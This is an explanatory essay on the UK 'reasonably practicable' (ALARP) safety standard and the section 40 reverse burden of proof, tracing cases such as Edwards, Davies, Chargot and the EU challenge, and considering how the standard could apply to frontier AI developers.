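# Making frontier AI developers prove they could not reasonably have done more for safety: ALARP-style duties and reverse burdens of proof

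## What do "reasonably practicable" and "reverse burden of proof" mean?

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main statute on workplace safety in Great Britain, requires employers, and others whose work creates danger, to protect people from it "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a national regulator, enforces the Act together with local authorities and several specialist regulators. If a company is tried for doing too little, section 40 requires it to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

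Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from this law. They concern frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adopts a UK government definition that compares each system with the most advanced models of its day, so a company can stop counting as a frontier developer if its models don't keep up.

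The British rule combines a standard with a burden of proof. The standard sets how much a company must do to reduce a risk, and the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence doesn't show whether the company did enough.

### The standard

The classic statement of the standard, from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), predates the 1974 Act. A miner's widow sued over an insecure underground roadway. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the owner could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

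Lord Justice Asquith explained that the phrase requires the owner to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice, so that there is "a gross disproportion between them", the owner has done enough. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry, in a passage that HSE quotes in its guidance to inspectors.

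"Reasonably practicable" therefore requires less than "physically possible", and also less than "practicable" on its own, which appears in some safety regulations. HSE's *Proving the offence*, a guide to evidence in prosecutions, explains that a duty to do what is "practicable" applies regardless of cost and is limited only by current knowledge and invention. Where a statute uses "shall" with no qualifying phrase, even impossibility is no excuse.

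Engineers and regulators more often use the term ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", for the level of risk that remains once a company has met the SFAIRP standard. HSE regards the two as the same test, though a criminal charge must use the phrase in the legislation. Both are part of what lawyers call a goal-setting duty. HSE describes the Act as setting out what the duty holder (the person or organisation that creates the risk) must achieve, but not how.

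The most important word in the Edwards formula is "gross". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* presumes that the duty holder will adopt any measure that reduces the risk, unless the duty holder can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE gives deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not.

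### A worked sum

A less extreme case shows how the test departs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that a factory could fit a guard to a machine for £50,000. Without the guard, each of ten workers runs a 1-in-10,000 risk of death every year, and the machine will run for ten more years. The guard would remove the risk completely. The expected number of deaths avoided is:

10 workers × 10 years × 1/10,000 = 0.01

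At an illustrative £2 million per death, the benefit comes to £20,000. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure is justified only if its benefits exceed its costs, so the employer would not have to buy the guard. Under the gross disproportion test, the employer divides the cost by the benefit, which gives 2.5, and compares the result with a "disproportion factor", the multiple above which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 3, the employer must be ready to spend up to £60,000, so it has to buy the guard.

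The answer is the same with HSE's current figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the total cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human loss and the rest is financial. This raises the benefit of the guard to £22,640 and the spending limit to £67,920. Discounting future benefits at 1.5% a year, the rate HSE recommends for health and safety, lowers the limit to roughly £63,000, still well above the price of the guard.

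Other inputs would reverse the result. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* still gives a 2003 value of £1,336,800 per death. An employer who compared today's price for the guard with a limit based on that value, £40,104, would leave the machine unguarded. So would an employer who used the current value with a factor of 2, which gives a limit of £45,280.

The choice of factor has little legal basis. The figure of 3 comes from HSE's evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE describes these as rules of thumb. It has no formula for when disproportion becomes gross, and it notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance either. HSE inferred from Tucker's remark that a larger risk justifies a larger factor.

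HSE's checklist gives the example of a bigger hazard, a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340 others. The estimated chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, eliminating the danger is worth only £9,283, because the event is so unlikely. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, which HSE treats as about the highest one would expect, the company need spend no more than about £93,000. That limit rises in proportion to the estimated frequency, so if the explosion were ten times likelier, it would be about £930,000. HSE warns that inputs to these calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the ratio of a safeguard's cost to its benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin, the company has not made a compelling case for leaving the safeguard out. The difficulty would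 be worse for frontier AI, where Koessler and colleagues judge risk estimates to be "still highly unreliable".

### How inspectors apply it

Inspectors seldom need such calculations. They usually compare the employer's controls with "relevant good practice", meaning the controls that HSE has already accepted as satisfying the law for that kind of risk. An employer may choose another method but must show that it works at least as well, and cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less than good practice requires.

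Where a technology is too new to have an established practice, HSE expects the duty holder to follow existing practice as far as it applies and then consider what more it could do. Each further measure is presumed to be required, and the comparison of risk and sacrifice becomes important only at this stage. Even then, HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis alone decide whether a measure is required.

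Several features of HSE's approach would matter to any industry that came under the same duty:

- A firm cannot plead poverty. HSE disregards the size and finances of the individual duty holder, so a struggling factory must fit the same guard as a rich one.
- A few firms with unusually strict controls do not set the legal standard for everyone else. Equally, a practice that the whole industry shares may still fall short.
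- The standard can rise when better controls appear or when new evidence reveals a greater danger, and it can fall if a danger turns out to be smaller than people thought.
- Some risk remains. HSE accepts that people will sometimes be hurt even where a company has done everything reasonably practicable.

ALARP differs from a risk threshold, which is a fixed level of risk that a company may not exceed, whatever it costs to stay below it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. ALARP sets no such limit, so on its own it would permit a very large risk if reducing that risk cost enough. British regulators prevent this by using both. In the nuclear industry, they treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable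 and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. HSE does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk.

### The dispute over "gross"

Judges introduced the word "gross", and at least one has criticised it. In Quantum v Baker (2011), a judge described the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", since the statute required an employer only to do all that was reasonably practicable. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes this in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, its commentary on the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). The review recommended new regulations under the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. It also argued that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable.

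Ministers seem to have chosen a milder course. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, they intend to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that the phrase will survive in some form. In its *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* (2026), the UK government promised to carry out the reforms by December 2027. But Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that a think tank had found some clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

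HSE's guidance still uses the Edwards test. But a new law that uses the words "reasonably practicable", for AI or anything else, will raise the same argument unless it specifies how far a safety measure's cost can exceed its benefit before the measure is no longer required.

### The burden

Asquith's sentence in Edwards ends with the mine owners discharging "the onus on them". "Onus" here means the burden of proof, which has its own legal terms.

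The **legal burden** is the duty to prove a disputed fact. Whoever bears it loses on that issue if they fail to prove the fact. Lawyers also call it the persuasive burden, and HSE's guide to prosecutions lists the names "probative" and "ultimate" burden too. In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally bears the legal burden on every element of the offence.

The **evidential burden** is lighter. A party who bears only this burden has to produce enough evidence for the court to take the issue seriously. In the usual example, an accused who claims self-defence must point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence.

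The **standard of proof** is a separate matter: how convincing the proof has to be. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which means that magistrates or jurors should convict only if they are sure. Claimants in civil cases need only prove their case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. The lower standard also applies to an accused person who bears a legal burden.

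A **reverse burden** moves to the accused a burden that the prosecution would normally carry. It may be legal or merely evidential. In R v Lambert (2001), Lord Steyn thought that a legal burden on the accused was a "far more drastic interference" with the right to be presumed innocent than an evidential burden. Section 40 imposes a legal burden.

Suppose the employer never bought the machine guard and is prosecuted, and the court accepts a disproportion factor of 3. Some expert witnesses put each worker's yearly risk of death at 1 in 10,000, in which case the employer should have bought the guard. Others put it at 1 in 20,000, which halves the benefit to £11,320 and the spending limit to £33,960, so the employer did not have to buy it. The court finds the two estimates equally persuasive.

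If the prosecution bears the legal burden, the employer is acquitted, because the prosecution has not made the court sure that the guard was reasonably practicable. Placing an evidential burden on the employer changes little, because the experts who favour the lower figure supply enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must still disprove it. If the employer bears the legal burden, it is convicted, because it had to show that gross disproportion was more likely than not and the evidence is only evenly balanced.

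Policy writers often use "burden of proof" more loosely. When they propose that a company should bear the burden of proving its product safe, they may mean only that it must satisfy a regulator before going ahead, with no trial. Companies usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British operators of some hazardous plants must submit one, and HSE can reject it if the design does not reduce risks ALARP. An operator whose safety case fails may have to redesign the plant or stop work, but the failure is not itself a crime. The nuclear taskforce thought even this requirement had gone too far, and wanted safety cases to serve the operators themselves again instead of being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

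A legislature can choose the standard and the burden separately. It could require only those safeguards that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still make employers prove that they had complied. The owner of the unguarded machine could easily do so, because the guard's £50,000 cost exceeds its £22,640 benefit. Or the legislature could keep the gross disproportion test and put the whole burden of proof on the prosecution. The owner would then have a duty to buy the guard, but an owner who didn't buy it would have a good chance of acquittal whenever experts disagreed about the risk.

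## How does section 40 make UK employers prove they could have done no more?

Before 1974, many British safety laws required employers to do something "so far as is reasonably practicable" without specifying who had to prove what was practicable. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered this question in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons Ltd* (1967, usually cited as 1968), a Scottish claim for damages.

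In 1964, Alexander Nimmo was unloading bales of pulp from railway wagons at a factory when the bale under his feet tipped. He fell and fractured his skull and three ribs. The Factories Act 1961 required factories to keep every working place safe so far as is reasonably practicable. Nimmo claimed that his working place had not been safe, but he deliberately did not claim that his employer could reasonably have made it safe. The employer, which had not loaded the wagons, argued that he had no case without that second claim, and two Scottish courts agreed.

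Lord Reid explained that if the worker bore the burden, he would have to name a method by which the employer could have made the place safe, and bring evidence for it. If the employer bore the burden, the worker could wait for the employer's evidence and cross-examine its witnesses. A majority of the Lords put the burden on the employer. They held that where a statute's wording left the matter open, a court should consider what harm Parliament wanted to prevent and how easily each side could prove its case.

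Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* sets the rule for criminal trials. When the charge is a failure to do something so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP), "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The section also covers duties to do what is "practicable" and to use the "best practicable means".

In 1975 an MP, Mr Skeet, asked the government to move the burden back to the prosecution. Harold Walker, an employment minister, refused, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. He said the section put the burden of proof "beyond doubt", and that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable because their duty required them to. On this view, a careful employer loses little under section 40, because it only has to show the court the thinking it did before the accident.

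### What each side has to prove

The Act's main duties are in sections 2 and 3. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees. Section 3 requires them to run their businesses without exposing other people, such as customers, contractors and passers-by, to health or safety risks. Both duties apply so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP).

Section 33 makes it an offence to breach either duty. The maximum penalty is now two years in prison, a fine or both, as the Court of Appeal noted in *R v AH Ltd* (2021), a care-home case that became the most direct challenge to section 40. A director or manager can also be guilty under section 37, but only if the prosecution proves that the company committed its offence with that person's consent or connivance, or because of their neglect.

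The prosecution must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused owed the duty, which may mean proving that the accused was an employer and that the injured person was at work. It must also prove that the accused's activities exposed someone to a risk. An injury is often the best evidence of a risk, but the offence does not require anyone to have been injured.

In *Smith v Gatwick Airport Ltd* (2003), the High Court considered how much evidence of risk a prosecution needs. Urwashi Patel, an airline passenger, was riding through a doorway on a buggy for disabled travellers when a fire door began to close. She put out her hand to stop it, and a screw that stuck out about 3 millimetres from the door stripped the skin from her finger. Nobody could explain why the door had come off its magnetic catch, and the inspector who brought the case admitted he wasn't sure what had happened. A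 district judge dismissed the charge for lack of evidence that the airport had exposed anyone to risk.

Mr Justice Harrison overruled her. He called it an "irresistible inference" that the door and the screw had caused the injury. The prosecution still had to prove exposure to risk, not just that an accident had happened. But a fire door that closed when it shouldn't and had a protruding screw was enough for the airport to have a case to answer. The airport's barrister argued that the prosecution must also produce some evidence that a further precaution was reasonably practicable before section 40 applied. Harrison doubted this but did not have to decide it.

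Once the prosecution has proved the duty and the risk, the accused must prove on the balance of probabilities that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In the earlier example of the unguarded machine, the prosecution would have to prove that the company employed the workers and that the machine endangered them, but would not have to prove anything about the guard or its price.

However, prosecutors rarely leave it to the defence to present evidence of what the accused could reasonably have done. HSE advises them to include it in their own case, because they may lose the opportunity once that case closes. Lawyers call this "advance rebuttal". The evidence may include expert testimony, official guidance or other firms' practices. It can also matter at sentencing, when the court may consider how far the accused fell short of the standard.

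Section 17 of the Act creates a similar reverse burden for firms that depart from an Approved Code of Practice, which gives official instructions on how to comply. If the prosecution proves that the accused did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court treats the breach as proven unless the accused shows that it complied with the law in another way.

### The human rights challenge: R v Davies

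Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone charged with a criminal offence the right to be presumed innocent until proved guilty. Defendants began to argue that section 40 breached this right. They usually asked judges to "read it down", or interpret it narrowly enough to respect the Convention, so that the accused would bear only an evidential burden. At least one Crown Court judge did so, as the law firm CMS reported in *Health and safety prosecutions*, while others kept the legal burden.

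The Court of Appeal resolved the conflict in R v Davies in December 2002. David Janway Davies ran a plant hire firm. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, he had just told a subcontractor he could go home because there was no more work that day. Davies then shouted to an employee to park a JCB, a heavy digging vehicle, near the truck Davies was working on. The employee reversed towards the truck with a restricted view behind him and crushed the subcontractor to death between the two vehicles.

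Davies argued at Sheffield Crown Court that he had done everything reasonably practicable, because the shouted instruction and the JCB's flashing lights should have alerted the man. The judge told the jury that Davies had to prove this on the balance of probabilities. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him £15,000 and ordered him to pay £22,544.32 in prosecution costs. Davies appealed over the burden of proof.

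Lord Justice Tuckey, who gave the Court of Appeal's judgment, had no doubt that Parliament had imposed a legal burden. He acknowledged that the accused therefore "may be convicted while a reasonable doubt exists". Jurors who were unsure whether Davies could reasonably have done more would have to convict him, because he had not satisfied them that he couldn't.

That did not settle the appeal, because the European Court of Human Rights had already accepted in Salabiaku v France (1988) that criminal law may contain presumptions against the accused, within reasonable limits. The state had to justify the burden as necessary and proportionate. Tuckey weighed the rights of the accused against the interests of the community, with "due regard" for the choice that Parliament had made, and used three questions that Lord Hope had posed in a terrorism case, Kebilene:

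- What must the prosecution prove before the burden passes to the accused?
- What must the accused then prove, and is it difficult to prove or something the accused knows or can readily find out?
- What threat to society did Parliament want to combat?

The court concluded that the legal burden was justified, for five reasons, which the Court of Appeal later summarised in *R v AH Ltd*:

1. The Act regulates work in order to protect people. Duty holders have chosen to go into business, probably for gain, and are in charge of what they do. By entering a regulated field they accept the controls that go with it.
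2. The accused does not have to prove anything until the prosecution has proved that the accused owed the duty and breached the safety standard, which under section 3 means exposing someone to risk.
3. The accused knows the facts that the defence depends on, so they should not be hard to prove. The court then judges objectively whether the accused should have done more.
4. An evidential burden would shift the trial's focus from what the accused did, or ought to have done, to what the enforcing authority thought the accused should have done. In complicated cases, which may be the most serious, the prosecution might struggle because only the accused had the relevant expertise.
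5. The accused did not face imprisonment.

The third and fourth reasons concern different kinds of knowledge. A company usually knows better than anyone which precautions it took. Tuckey thought this was especially true of state-of-the-art technology and complicated processes, which makes the point relevant to AI developers. It is less certain that the company also knows better which other precautions were available, because that depends on how much expertise exists outside the company. In Davies's own case, an inspector could have understood the danger of a reversing JCB as well as he did.

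Tuckey also drew support from European law, which allowed member states to impose safety duties with no exception for unforeseeable events. In a case decided in 2007, the European Commission argued unsuccessfully that Britain's qualified duty was too weak.

### R v Chargot: an unexplained death

The House of Lords approved Davies six years later, in a case about a construction site accident. In 2003 Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. There were no witnesses, and investigators found various shortcomings but never established the precise cause, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*.

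Prosecutors charged his employer, Chargot Limited, under section 2 and the principal contractor, Ruttle Contracting Limited, under section 3. They also charged a director, George Henry Ruttle, under section 37. A jury at Preston Crown Court convicted all three, and the court fined them and ordered them to pay costs, according to *House of Lords ruling on the burden on the Prosecution*, a note from the barristers' chambers 9SJS.

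On the main question, the Lords decided that the prosecution did not have to identify and prove the particular things the companies had done wrong. Sections 2 and 3 require a result, so the prosecution has to prove only that the accused failed to achieve it. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2008), a case note from a London solicitors' association, adds that prosecutors must still do more than assert that a state of affairs existed, and must give defendants fair notice of the case against them. The risk must also be real, not fanciful.

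Lord Hope, with whom the other judges agreed, compared section 40's burden of proof with two other reverse burdens, because courts have no general rule for deciding which are acceptable. In R v Lambert, a drugs case, judges had held that a legal burden undermined the presumption of innocence, since people carrying a package might not know what was in it. In R v Johnstone, a trade marks case, they had accepted a legal burden because traders can reasonably be expected to take some care over where their goods come from. Lord Hope thought employers were more like the traders, because they could reasonably accept the principles behind sections 2 and 3 and had "the means of fulfilling that responsibility".

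He made the comparison in a single paragraph. The New Zealand legal blog post *Don't mention rights* (2008), which reproduces it, called his approach "direct – almost casual" but refreshing. British courts have sometimes been more demanding. In R v Keogh (2007), which HSE cites as a contrast with Davies, the Court of Appeal reduced a reverse burden in the Official Secrets Act 1989 to an evidential one to protect the right to a fair trial.

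Lord Hope held that the Court of Appeal had decided Davies correctly and "essentially for the right reasons", but he had difficulty with part of its reasoning. He seems to have objected to a sentence by Tuckey, quoted in the case summary *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, which said that the prosecution might face a real dispute about whether there had been a breach if an accident's cause was "unknown or debatable". Nobody knew why Riley's truck had overturned, but this did not help the defendants. *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (Green and Moody, 2021) points out that Lord Hope took the injury itself to demonstrate that the employer had failed to ensure the worker's safety.

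This makes the second of the Davies reasons weaker than it first appears. Tuckey had reassured defendants that proving a breach was "not a formality", but after Chargot it may be close to a formality when an employee dies or is injured at work. The prosecution still has to prove that the accused owed the duty, but the main dispute is likely to be over reasonable practicability, where the accused bears the burden. If nobody has been hurt, proving a real risk may be harder.

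The fifth reason no longer applied either, because the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 had introduced prison sentences of up to two years for these offences. Tuckey had called the absence of prison "undoubtedly an important factor", but Lord Hope decided that the change did not make the burden disproportionate to the legislation's purpose. Green and Moody report that about 8% of health and safety convictions in 2019/20 led to immediate custody. The average fine that year was £110,000 per conviction, up from £27,000 five years earlier.

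### R v AH Ltd: the challenge that failed on precedent

The defence in *R v AH Ltd* challenged the remaining reasons. The case arose from the death in 2015 of a nursing-home resident whose legs were seriously burned by scalding water while two carers were bathing her. The prosecution alleged that AH Ltd, which owned the home, could have prevented the death by fitting and maintaining suitable thermostatic mixer valves, which limit the water temperature. It claimed that the valve on her bath was the wrong type, had not been serviced and was defective, and that the company had not trained or supervised its staff properly. The company and one of its directors, Mr SJ, pleaded not guilty, and the trial had not yet taken place.

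Before the trial, both sides asked Mrs Justice Thornton to decide who bore the burden on reasonable practicability. She ruled that the defendants bore both the evidential and the legal burden, and they sought permission to appeal.

The company's barrister, Jamas Hodivala, first argued that reasonable practicability was part of the offence, not a defence to it. Parliament could have created an absolute duty with a separate defence, but had written the qualification into the duty. Judges are more willing to accept a reverse burden if the prosecution must still prove the essential ingredients of an offence and the accused need only establish an exception. Hodivala said Tuckey had recognised the qualification as an element of the offence but had then called it a "defence" throughout his assessment of proportionality. HSE's guide to prosecutions also treats reasonable practicability as a limit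 on the duty, not a defence, following the Court of Appeal's 2006 decision in R v HTM Ltd.

Hodivala also disputed the idea that defendants charged with regulatory offences deserve less protection than those charged with "truly criminal" ones. In 2010 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had called the distinction "familiar but misleading". He argued that it made little sense to weaken the presumption of innocence for a regulatory offence punishable by prison.

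His other arguments concerned how trials work in practice:

- HSE has strong investigative powers, and the volume of material that the prosecution had gathered in this case showed that it could investigate the facts for itself.
- Both sides call experts in almost every health and safety trial, so the prosecution doesn't depend on the accused to explain what was practicable.
- Since 1994 courts have been able to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence, which gives defendants a reason to explain themselves even without a reverse burden.
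- Prosecutors already tell the jury what the accused should have done, so an evidential burden would not change the focus of the trial.
- Road accidents injured 160,597 people in 2018, yet prosecutors have to prove every element of dangerous and careless driving. A large number of injuries therefore does not, on its own, justify a reverse burden.

HSE advises prosecutors to rebut the defence in advance by presenting the evidence that Tuckey thought an evidential burden would force them to bring. This supports the point about the trial's focus. But presenting evidence is easier than making a jury sure, so switching to an evidential burden could still decide a case in which the experts were evenly matched, such as the unguarded machine case.

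John Cooper, representing the director, added that Davies was decided when the offence did not carry a prison sentence, but his client faced up to two years.

The Court of Appeal refused permission. Lord Justice Bean held that the court was bound by the House of Lords' express approval of Davies in Chargot. He accepted that this approval might not have been strictly necessary to the Lords' decision, because they had been asked a slightly different question, but he considered it clear enough to be binding anyway. The argument about prison failed for the same reason, since Parliament had already introduced the new sentences when the Lords approved Davies.

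Bean said there was "nothing disproportionate" about the reverse burden, and that even without Chargot the court would have had great difficulty treating Davies as wrongly decided. But he discussed Hodivala's arguments in only three paragraphs and did not go through them one by one. The law firm DWF, in *Is it time to reverse the burden of section 40*, considered the defence submissions sensible and arguably compelling.

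The legal authority for section 40 is therefore stronger than the reasoning behind it. Davies is the only case in which a court weighed the burden at length, and that was before prison sentences were introduced and before Chargot made a breach easier to prove. Courts bound by Chargot cannot reconsider the burden, so a defendant would have to persuade the Supreme Court or Parliament to do so.

### Appeals against inspectors' notices

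Inspectors usually enforce the Act without prosecuting, and they can act earlier by serving notices. Compass Chambers' *Appeals against improvement and prohibition notices*, a barristers' guide, sets out when they may do so. An inspector may serve an improvement notice if they think someone is breaking the law, or has broken it and is likely to continue. To serve a prohibition notice, the inspector must think that an activity carries, or will carry, a risk of serious personal injury, but need not think that anyone has committed an offence.

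Employers can appeal against either kind of notice to an employment tribunal, as HSE's *Employment tribunals* explains. Section 40 applies only to "proceedings for an offence", which these appeals are not, so it does not settle who bears the burden of proof in them. In *TMF Dordon Ltd v Mr A Nayar*, an employment tribunal required the inspector to prove the alleged breaches of health and safety law.

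That ruling does not clearly settle who must prove reasonable practicability in a notice appeal, as section 40 does for a criminal trial. An inspector might have to prove only that the employer exposed people to risk, or also that the employer could reasonably have done more about it. Nimmo offers some support for putting the second burden on the employer, since the Lords did so in a civil claim, where section 40 did not apply. But Nimmo concerned an injured worker's claim for damages under a different statute, whereas a notice appeal is about whether an official was right to intervene.

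An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides the case or the employer withdraws the appeal. A prohibition notice stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal orders otherwise, so the employer may have to stop the activity before either side has proved its case.

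## What did the European Commission's challenge to the UK test decide?

The European Commission argued that British law was too lenient on employers, while defendants such as Davies were arguing that section 40 was too harsh. The Commission can sue member states that fail to carry out European law. In Case C-127/05, it took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) in the 1974 Act, and lost.

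### The directive and the complaint

The case concerned Directive 89/391, usually called the Framework Directive, which European governments adopted in June 1989. A directive sets aims that each member state must achieve through its own legislation. Article 5(1) requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", with no mention of what is practicable.

Article 5(4) allows member states to limit an employer's responsibility when an occurrence is due to unusual and unforeseeable circumstances "beyond the employers' control", or to an exceptional event whose consequences the employer could not have avoided despite taking all due care. Lawyers call this kind of exception force majeure. It does not mention cost, and the directive's preamble states that workers' safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations".

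The governments deliberately left the British phrase out of the framework directive. Some earlier safety directives contained it, and the UK and Ireland asked for it again. *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, an article from the European trade unions' research institute (ETUI-REHS), reports that the two countries were outvoted and that the Belgian delegation called weighing costs against benefits unacceptable.

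The Commission first complained to the UK in a formal letter of 29 September 1997. The UK replied with court decisions that it thought proved its law adequate. The Commission was not persuaded and brought its action on 21 March 2005. Paolo Mengozzi, the Advocate General (a member of the Court who gives a public, non-binding opinion before the judges rule), gave his on 18 January 2007. The judges ruled on 14 June 2007.

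In the European Court of Justice case *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission accepted that no employer could be required to provide a risk-free workplace. But it argued that, once an accident had happened, the employer should answer for any harm to a worker unless the case fell within Article 5(4). British law allowed a second exception, for employers who could prove that prevention would have been grossly disproportionate in money, time or trouble.

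### The UK's defence

The UK replied that this defence was very narrow. It described its system as "automatic" criminal liability, which an employer, whatever its finances, could escape only by showing gross disproportion. The UK added that criminal penalties deter employers more than damages do, because employers can insure against damages.

The UK also denied that the directive regulated liability. It read Article 5(1) as identifying who had to protect workers and Articles 6 to 12 as setting out what that person had to do, and it argued that each state could decide what should happen when the person failed. As a fallback, it claimed that SFAIRP had exactly the same scope as Article 5(4).

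The fallback was the weakest part of the defence. An employer who leaves a known hazard in place because removing it would cost fifty times the benefit is not facing anything unforeseeable or beyond its control. The Court dismissed the case on other grounds and never ruled on this argument.

Officials made a more practical argument to Agence Europe, which reported it in *Commission's arguments against United Kingdom on health and safety at work* (2007). They said British courts had to apply written safety law to the letter, so an unqualified duty to "ensure" safety would demand the impossible. Their example was an employee who ignores a warning sign, breaks down a locked door, climbs onto a flat roof and falls off. The employer has plainly not eliminated the risk, although it has done everything reasonable. The example supports having some exception, but not necessarily one based on cost,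 since Article 5(4) might well excuse the same employer.

The UK also pointed to its accident record. A 2007 HSE press release, *European Court supports UK safety laws*, gives 1.1 workplace deaths per 100,000 workers in Great Britain in 2003, against a European average of 2.5. ETUI-REHS objected that accident figures leave out most deaths from work-related disease and that employers underreport injuries. It cited HSE research that estimated 1,300 injuries causing at least three days' absence per 100,000 workers, when employers had reported only 412. It also doubted that a single clause could explain the performance of a whole system of inspectors, laws and institutions, which seems right.

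### The judgment

The European Court of Justice considered the complaint in two steps. It started with liability, because the Commission was in effect arguing that employers must be liable for every workplace accident, whether or not they were at fault.

The judges found that the directive did not require liability without fault. Article 5(1) created a general duty of safety "without specifying any form of liability". The Commission had argued that Article 5(4) would be pointless unless employers were otherwise liable without fault, but the judges read it as only explaining how much room states had when they wrote the directive into national law. They also found that rejecting the British phrase in 1989 did not mean that governments had chosen liability without fault. The minutes of the Council of Ministers showed that the phrase's supporters had proposed it to solve a problem for common-law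 courts, which had to read statutes literally. Finally, the Commission had not shown why liability without fault was the only way to improve safety.

The second step was to decide whether SFAIRP required British employers to do less to prevent accidents than the directive did. That depended on how much the directive required, and here the Commission's concessions hurt its case. It called the duty absolute, yet accepted that some risk could remain, and even that an employer might assess a risk as too small to need any precautions. It said the important point was that the employer would still be responsible if an accident followed, but the Court had just rejected that account of responsibility. Without it, the Commission had not explained what the duty contained beyond the specific obligations elsewhere in the directive, so it could not show what the British clause took away.

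In an action against a member state, the Commission must prove the infringement and "may not rely on any presumption". The Court found that the Commission had not proved an infringement, dismissed the case and ordered it to pay the costs.

HSE announced that the Court had "upheld" the phrase, which overstates the result. In its own press release, *La Cour rejette le recours de la Commission contre la clause* (2007), the Court said that the Commission had not proved its case to the required legal standard. To find that SFAIRP complied with the directive, the judges would have had to compare the two duties, and they never did. In a British criminal trial, a similar gap in the evidence would have counted against the employer under section 40.

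In *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, Stewart (2007) argued that the Commission's main difficulty arose because it could not contest the UK government's account of British law. He thought the Commission might have done better to wait for a real dispute between British litigants, whose lawyers could have argued about how the clause worked in practice.

ETUI-REHS described a dispute in which the clause affected what an employer had to do, and punishment and compensation were not at issue. In 1994 a tiger killed Trevor Smith, a keeper at Howletts Wild Animal Park in Kent, while he was cleaning its enclosure. It was the zoo's third fatal accident in ten years. The local authority served a notice prohibiting direct contact between keepers and adult tigers, and the zoo appealed. A tribunal cancelled the notice, and in 1996 the High Court agreed that the authority could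 not ban a dangerous practice that belonged to the "essential nature of the business". The decision depended more on the character of the zoo than on any weighing of costs and benefits, so it is an imperfect test of gross disproportion. But it suggests that SFAIRP could reduce what employers had to do before an accident, which the Commission failed to establish.

### The Advocate General's doubts about cost

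Mengozzi had also recommended dismissing the case, for much the same reason. He said the directive did not require a "totally risk-free working environment" and that the Commission had misread it. However, he went further than the judges on money.

*Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007), in the *New Law Journal*, quotes the relevant passages. Mengozzi thought an employer's conduct should depend on whether it was "technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk". The British test also balanced the cost of removing a danger against the harm workers might suffer, even where the employer could remove it. He considered this incompatible with Article 5(1), because European law appeared to put the protection of the individual worker ahead of the employer's finances.

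He was willing to assume, as the UK claimed, that the balance would rarely favour the employer, but he objected to weighing cost against safety at all. If he was right, the test would fail even though it let employers omit a precaution only when its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Mengozzi still advised the Court to reject the case because, in his view, the Commission had attacked SFAIRP only as a limit on liability, not on the duty of prevention. ETUI-REHS found this hard to accept, and noted that the judge who prepared the report for the hearing had understood the Commission's case differently. The Court did consider the duty of prevention, but it resolved the point without deciding whether cost could count.

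Commentators therefore disagreed about how much had been settled. McDonald, a barrister, thought the opinion gave injured workers a persuasive argument that only technical feasibility should matter. If the Commission brought a new case on that basis, he would normally expect the Court to accept it. He also suggested that workers might rely on European law directly against employers that were part of the state. Gatehouse Chambers' *European law directly applied to pre Brexit personal injury claim* describes a claimant who tried this in Wetherell v Student Loans Company Ltd. The claimant argued that a directive imposed a strict duty concerning work equipment, and the courts had to decide whether the company counted as an arm of the state.

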